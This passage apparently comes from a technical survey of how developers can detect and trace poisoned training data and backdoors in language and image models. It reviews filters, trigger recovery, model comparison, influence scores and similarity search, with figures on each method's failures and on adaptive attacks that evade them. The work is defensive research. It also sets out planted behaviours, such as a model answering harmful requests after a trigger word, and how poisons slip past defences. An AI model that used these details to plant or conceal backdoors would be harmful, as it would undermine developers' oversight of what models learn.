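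The rules mostly check a document's layout, not whether its contents are correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that filters for ordinary text let through 16.4% of the output from a tarpit, and 91.9% after a trivial change in formatting. A developer therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured on one batch of poisons will hold for the next.

Filters that look for unusual text can do even worse. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two of them on poisoned fine-tuning data for three tasks. The first used an older language model to measure perplexity, on the theory that poisons would be harder to predict than normal text. With at most 5% of clean examples wrongly flagged, it caught 2.8% of the poisons for one task and none for the other two. The poisons were easier to predict than the clean examples, with a median perplexity of 59 against 233 in one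 case. A filter like this discards a larger share of the clean data than of the poison, which leaves the corpus slightly more poisoned.

Reversing the filter would have caught many of these poisons, but a defender would need to know in advance which direction to search. The researchers compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and reported the attack's success at a poison rate of 5%. Perplexity doesn't depend on how many poisons there are, so if poisons were rarer, they would be no easier to recognise, and a much smaller share of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

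*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines poisons designed to make a model reveal private training data. The researchers tried three anomaly-detection programs and a language model that judged each example on points such as relevance, safety and confidentiality. Most set-ups found no poisons, and one of the better ones found 40%. The poisons resembled normal examples on the same subject and contained nothing openly harmful, so a judge that considered each example separately had little evidence for flagging them.

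### Looking for what poisons have in common

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, take a different approach to poisoned captioned images. They reason that a small group of poisons can change a model only if their effects add up, so the poisons must have something in common even if each looks normal. An attacker who removes every connection between them may weaken the attack.

TraceGuard first uses an existing model to turn each image and caption into an embedding. It then calculates six measures of how the example relates to the rest of the collection. One of them takes the ten images most similar to image i and averages how closely their captions resemble caption i:

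support(i) = (1/10) × Σⱼ similarity(caption i, caption j).

A low value means the caption is out of place among the captions of similar images. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the collection, or test whether the caption fits better with a phrase removed.

The program combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a point where these counts drop, which gives a first group of suspect examples. Next, it searches for uncommon phrases that many of these examples share, or for a small set with much more extreme values than the rest, and uses these to revise the group. It then discards the group that stands out most clearly from the remaining data. None of these steps requires the poison rate or the purpose of the attack as an input.

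Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After filtering with TraceGuard, 13 of the attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

Removing most of the poisons did not always stop an attack. Against one attack, called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate stayed above 90%. When the researchers removed the poisons that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing every poison reduced the success rate to 1.6%. Hu and colleagues' demand for near-perfect recognition was justified in this case, because the attacker had planted many more poisons than the attack needed.

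The poison rates in these tests were also far higher than the rates that matter for web text. One test used 600 poisons in 100,000 examples, or one in 167, which is about 6,200 times the rate in the example corpus. Other tests used rates as high as one in two.

Li and colleagues varied the number of poisons from an attack called BadCLIP++. At each of the four rates they tested below 5%, TraceGuard missed every poison while still discarding 10% of the data. It had caught every poison from the same attack in the main comparison, where its removal figures imply a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. Its performance therefore depends on the collection as well as the attack.

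Another reason to doubt that the method would find 250 poisons in a large corpus is the size of its initial group of suspects. The smallest group TraceGuard considers is 1% of the data, or 2.6 million documents in the example corpus. Even if that group contained every poison and they all shared a phrase, the phrase would appear in only about one suspect in 10,000, which is probably too few for the program to treat it as a common pattern. The program would also need new measures for plain text, since its present ones compare images with captions.

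TraceGuard is less effective against an attacker who knows how it works. For one attack, adapting the poisons to the filter reduced the recognition rate from 100% to 12.7% without noticeably weakening the unfiltered attack. For BadCLIP++, a similar effort reduced recognition to 1% but also cut the unfiltered attack's success from 87% to 8%. Hiding the connections between poisons can therefore weaken an attack, but a defender can't rely on that.

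The program also discards examples from clean data. It removed 5 to 10% of the examples in three clean collections and 20% of those in a mixture of four sources. Within that mixture, it removed 6% of the examples from one source and 41% from another. At the overall rates, a developer would lose 13 million to 52 million documents from a clean version of the example corpus, and most of them could come from a few kinds of text.

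## Tracing a suspect behaviour back to its documents

A screening program is useful only if someone knows what to search for, and before training there may be no clue. After training, the model's behaviour may reveal what it learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues use this point to explain why they published their results. They note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender examines the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason, and adds that attackers must design poisons that survive post-training and any defences aimed at them.

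A random-sample audit doesn't use this advantage, because the auditor draws the sample without considering how the model behaves. To benefit from moving second, a developer has to notice the behaviour, connect it to particular documents, and then retrain or repair the model. Noticing may be the hardest part, since ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger. Although the attacker moves first, most detection methods are public, so the attacker can prepare for the known ones, but not for those that researchers invent after the corpus is complete.

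### Recovering the trigger

If investigators can work out the trigger from the model, a full-text index will list every document that contains it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how often a defender can work out the trigger. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. Poisons made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples, usually 10%. The defender had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

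The simplest method was the most successful. It adds a candidate string to about 150 test prompts and counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The researchers tested the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens this way, which takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranked them by how often they triggered the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a string never recovered the trigger, and instead produced strings that get round a model's safety training in general.

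The 14 successes somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate pool. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given token less than one time in five. A defender could test the whole vocabulary with about five times as many prompts, but longer triggers would take far more. The same 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, which would take 86 billion prompts to test. On the other hand, some of the failures came from models in which the backdoor had barely taken hold, so there was little for any method to find.

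A string can set off the behaviour without being the trigger. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked first, but that rank meant nothing because 97% of random candidates also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In another version, the real trigger ranked 345th, and searching a corpus for the 344 strings above it would probably return many irrelevant documents. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates with a second test, which measures how much a candidate weakens the connection between the prompt and the parameters responsible for refusals or another relevant behaviour. Real triggers tended to weaken it much more than other successful strings did.

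Even the right trigger may not appear in the poisoned documents. In one ToxScreen attack, the poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden in various ways but never by name, and the researchers used his name as the trigger. An exact search for it would have found none of the poisoned examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour, in up to 97% of tests, so investigators testing the model could have searched for the wrong politician. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack by Bouaziz and others that taught a model to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data.

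### When the trigger is an ordinary word

ToxScreen's single-token trigger was "pls", a common abbreviation of "please". Finding such a trigger is useful, but a search for it will return mostly harmless text. The table shows how much harmless text the search would return from the example corpus, assuming each of the 250 poisoned documents contains the trigger and every harmless use is in a different document.

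| Harmless uses of the trigger | Documents returned | Share that are poisons | Documents to read for a 95% chance of including a poison | Time to read everything returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | all | 1 | 4 hours |
| 1 per 100 million tokens | 2,850 | 1 in 11 | 33 | 48 hours |
| 1 per million tokens | 260,000 | 1 in 1,040 | 3,100 | 2.2 working years |
| 1 per 10,000 tokens | 26 million | 1 in 104,000 | 310,000 | 217 working years |

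Even for the most common word in the table, the search cuts the number of documents someone must read to find the first poisoned one from 3.1 million to 310,000. Finding the rest takes much longer. If the word occurs once per million tokens, it would be easier to delete everything the search returned, which is only 0.1% of the corpus, but doing the same for a word that occurs once per 10,000 tokens would remove 10%.

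Investigators who know the behaviour can narrow the results further. If a trigger word makes the model switch to German, they can look for pages where German follows that word. This fails when the poisoned documents don't show the behaviour, as with the German-influenced number lists in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Some triggers are topics rather than specific words. One ToxScreen attack made models disparage Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. A search for his name would return every page that mentions him, and deleting them all would leave the model with very little information about him.

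### Comparing a model with its earlier version

For poison added during fine-tuning, investigators can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find poisoning that needs no special trigger and affects one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The method was tested on 216 poisoned models from two families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0% to 4.8% of the total). The auditor could prompt both models but could not see their parameters or the training data.

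The method first gives both models the same 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. If these are p for the fine-tuned model and q for the base model, and m is their average, the difference at one position is

D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

D is zero when the models agree exactly. The program averages D over a task's prompts to measure how much fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on that task, then passes the three most affected tasks to the next stage. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the program then has both models write responses and searches for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. It raises an alarm if one phrase appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task.

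Sun and colleagues report that this method found the poisoned tasks and the planted content across a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models. Detection improved as the attack became more successful, as expected with a 60% threshold. That threshold would miss a slogan that appeared in 30% of responses. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

Comparing the models' internal workings can give similar leads. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity in ways that reveal the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. However, Sun and colleagues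 located the poisoned task no better with internal signals than with the models' outputs.

A recurring phrase can serve as a search query, so searching for a planted sentence should find the poisoned examples directly. A planted year or animal, which the researchers also tested, would match many harmless examples too. Those extra matches hardly matter in a fine-tuning set of 1,050 examples, because one person could read the whole set in 18 hours.

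Comparing a model with its base model is much less useful for tracing poisons in pretraining data, where investigators most need a lead, because the base model has already learned from them. An investigator might instead compare the finished model with a copy saved earlier in pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' runs with 250 poisons, the gibberish backdoor appeared only after about 45% of training, so an earlier copy would have lacked it. But that copy would also have differed from the finished model in many harmless ways, and none of these studies tests whether the backdoor would stand out among them.

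### Scoring documents by their influence

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each document contributed to a model's behaviour, usually with an influence score. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) uses a score that makes a first-order prediction of how much training on an item would push the model towards a chosen answer.

To see how this works, let B measure the suspect behaviour, for example the probability of a German answer after the trigger. Let L(z) be the model's loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. A simple training step on z changes the model's parameters by −η∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, B therefore changes by about

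influence(z) = −η × (∇B · ∇L(z)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with just two parameters, where ∇B is (2, 1), ∇L(z) is (−0.3, 0.1) and η is 0.01. The influence is −0.01 × (−0.6 + 0.1) = 0.005, so training on z once would raise the probability by about half a percentage point. A document with a negative score pushes the model the other way.

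Attribution is useful because a document can have a high score even if nothing in its text looks suspicious. But computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus once, and the scores are noisy. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) applied attribution to part of the pretraining data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning and which support science. Scores for single documents were too noisy to answer this, so Riedl combined them into 576 groups by topic and format. Making the model forget a high-scoring topic harmed the matching ability more than making it forget randomly chosen text, which is partial evidence that the group scores were right.

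Grouping documents works for broad abilities but would hide a small attack. If the example corpus were divided into 576 equal groups, each would hold about 450,000 documents. Even if all 250 poisoned documents were in one group, they would make up only one in 1,800 of its documents, probably too few to change the group's average noticeably.

How well individual scores need to work depends on whether investigators want to find many poisons or just one. Suppose that the scores of harmless documents follow a bell curve, and that the average poison scores 4.75 standard deviations above their mean. About 264 harmless documents would score at least that high, along with half of the poisons, so investigators could find about 125 poisons by reading fewer than 400 documents. If the average poison were only two standard deviations above the mean, 5.9 million harmless documents would score at least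 as high. That is too many to read, but a random sample of about 140,000 documents from this high-scoring group would have a 95% chance of including at least one poison. A random sample from the whole corpus would need 3.1 million documents for the same chance. Real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would make the poisons harder to pick out.

GradDiff, the whole-dataset method from Rosser and colleagues, identified the planted trait in data from Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack without being told what the trait was. That attack persists even after another model paraphrases every example. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written summary of the work, the data contained 4,000 poisoned responses, each with a clean counterpart, and the model was Gemma 3 12B. The planted preferences were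 for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK, and GradDiff found themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, respectively.

From those themes, a developer could learn what kind of preference to test for, but not which documents to delete. Searching for "Reagan" wouldn't help, since the attack works even after a filter has removed obvious references. To remove the poison, Rosser and colleagues had to know what it was. Barlark reports that when they used this knowledge and one of their methods to choose 1% of the poisoned documents and replace them with clean twins, the share of answers mentioning the planted subject fell from 63% to 31%. Replacing a random 1% reduced it only to 61%. So a few documents seem to have caused much of the effect, and the researchers could find them using influence scores. However, a web corpus has no clean twins to substitute,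 and the summary adds that the methods were slow and expensive even on this small dataset.

Scoring each document separately can also mislead when the effect depends on a combination of documents. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of their work on number lists, warn that this may limit any safety method that judges training data in isolation. Their German backdoor needed the clean lists as well as the poisoned ones, so an influence score could reasonably rank some clean lists highly. Deleting those clean lists might stop the behaviour in this model but leave every poisoned list in the corpus.

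### One confirmed poison as a query

Suppose a reviewer reads 30,000 random documents from the example corpus and confirms one poison. This is almost useless for estimating the poison rate, because the 95% interval runs from about 220 poisons in the corpus to about 48,000. If the poison came from a tip instead, it would give no estimate at all. Either way, the reviewer could use the document as a search query, which could lead to most of the other poisons.

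Investigators could convert every document into an embedding and sort the corpus by similarity to the confirmed poison. If 80% of the other 249 poisons were among the 10,000 most similar documents, one person could read those documents in a month and find about 199 more poisons. That would leave 50 in the corpus, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor. Finding 80% of the poisons by random reading would mean reading 80% of the corpus, which would take one person about 1,730 years.

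The 80% is an assumption, and it would be far too high for some attacks, because poisons with the same trigger can be about unrelated subjects, as they were in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In that case, investigators who already know which behaviour to test for can first use the poison they have to find the trigger. A document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in those experiments, contains 8,390 sequences of one to five tokens. Testing each on 150 prompts, as in ToxScreen, would take about 1.3 million prompts, around a third as many as Hughes and colleagues used per model. If one sequence reliably set off the behaviour, an exact search for it would list the other 249 poisons. This method would recover triggers of several tokens, which investigators could not find by guessing from the whole vocabulary.

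The best evidence for searching by similarity is still the work on images in *SAGE*, published in October 2026. By default, its method starts with 22 verified images, two of them poisons and the other 20 clean. It calculates an embedding for every image in the dataset and then takes a weighted vote among the verified ones:

score(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(τ × similarity(i, j)).

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the vote favours the closest matches. The program discards every image with a score of at least 0.5. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons for each of three attacks. Those attacks then succeeded in no more than 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean.

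The method worked less well in other tests. In a larger dataset of 100,000 images with 250 poisons, it found only about half of the poisons, though this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks, in which adding a trigger pattern to an image makes the model misclassify it, the success rate fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

In the tests with 50,000 images, the program wrongly discarded 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would discard 1.4 million to 2.7 million harmless documents from the example corpus. A developer could do without them, but investigators who wanted to confirm each poisoned document would again have too many to read.

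Finding the first two poisons may be harder than the search. *SAGE* cites an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons whose images had been subtly altered but whose labels had not. Many other defences need no known poison because they compare the data with a reference set that is supposed to be clean. The same earlier work found that five such defences failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One of the five did worse than chance with a single poison among 100 reference images.

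Contamination of this kind should be rare in a reference set drawn at random from a web corpus. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the example corpus would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of the 250 poisons. To teach the program a finer distinction, investigators might instead choose reference documents that closely resemble the known poison, for instance from the same site. This is riskier, because some of those documents may well be unrecognised poisons.

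### How far the tests are from a web corpus

None of these methods has traced a planted behaviour through a full pretraining corpus. The next table shows what each was tested on and what the defender started with.

| Method | Data | Poison rate | What the defender had or knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger look-up (ToxScreen) | Fewer than 2,500 fine-tuning examples per model | 1–10% | The behaviour and the model's parameters, with the trigger among the candidates |
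| Localize-and-Detect | 1,010 to 1,050 fine-tuning examples per model | 1.0–4.8% | The base model and a list of tasks that included the poisoned one |
| GradDiff | 4,000 poisoned responses and their clean twins | 50%, counting the twins | A clean version of the data, but not the planted subject |
| *SAGE* | 50,000 or 100,000 images | 0.25–1% | A few verified poisons and clean images |

The lowest poison rate in the table, 0.25%, is about 2,600 times the rate in the example corpus. This gap matters less for trigger look-up than for the other methods, because trigger look-up recovers the trigger from the model alone. If 250 poisons plant an equally strong backdoor in a model trained on a larger corpus, the trigger should be no harder to recover, and an exact search of the corpus will find it at any poison rate. Similarity and influence scores have to distinguish the poisons from every harmless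 document, so a larger corpus brings more false matches.

Riedl's study used the most similar kind of data, pretraining text, but it looked for the sources of broad abilities and involved no known poisons.

### Retraining without the suspects

Once investigators have a list of suspect documents, the surest test is to train the model again without them and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model is expensive, but a smaller one may be enough, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size they tried. A developer could train two 600-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens each, one with the suspect documents and one without. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each run would need about 1/470 as much as training the 13-billion-parameter model on the example corpus.

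If only the model trained on the suspect documents had the backdoor, that would be strong evidence against them. If neither model had it, the result would be harder to interpret. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an agent with 600 million parameters hardly learned the planted command even from 50,000 poisons, so a test on a small model could miss documents that affect a larger one.

A developer who can't afford to retrain the large model can train it further on examples that counter the behaviour. This nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia, and it requires knowing the behaviour but not which documents caused it. The developer must still find those documents before training the next model, which will probably use much of the same corpus.
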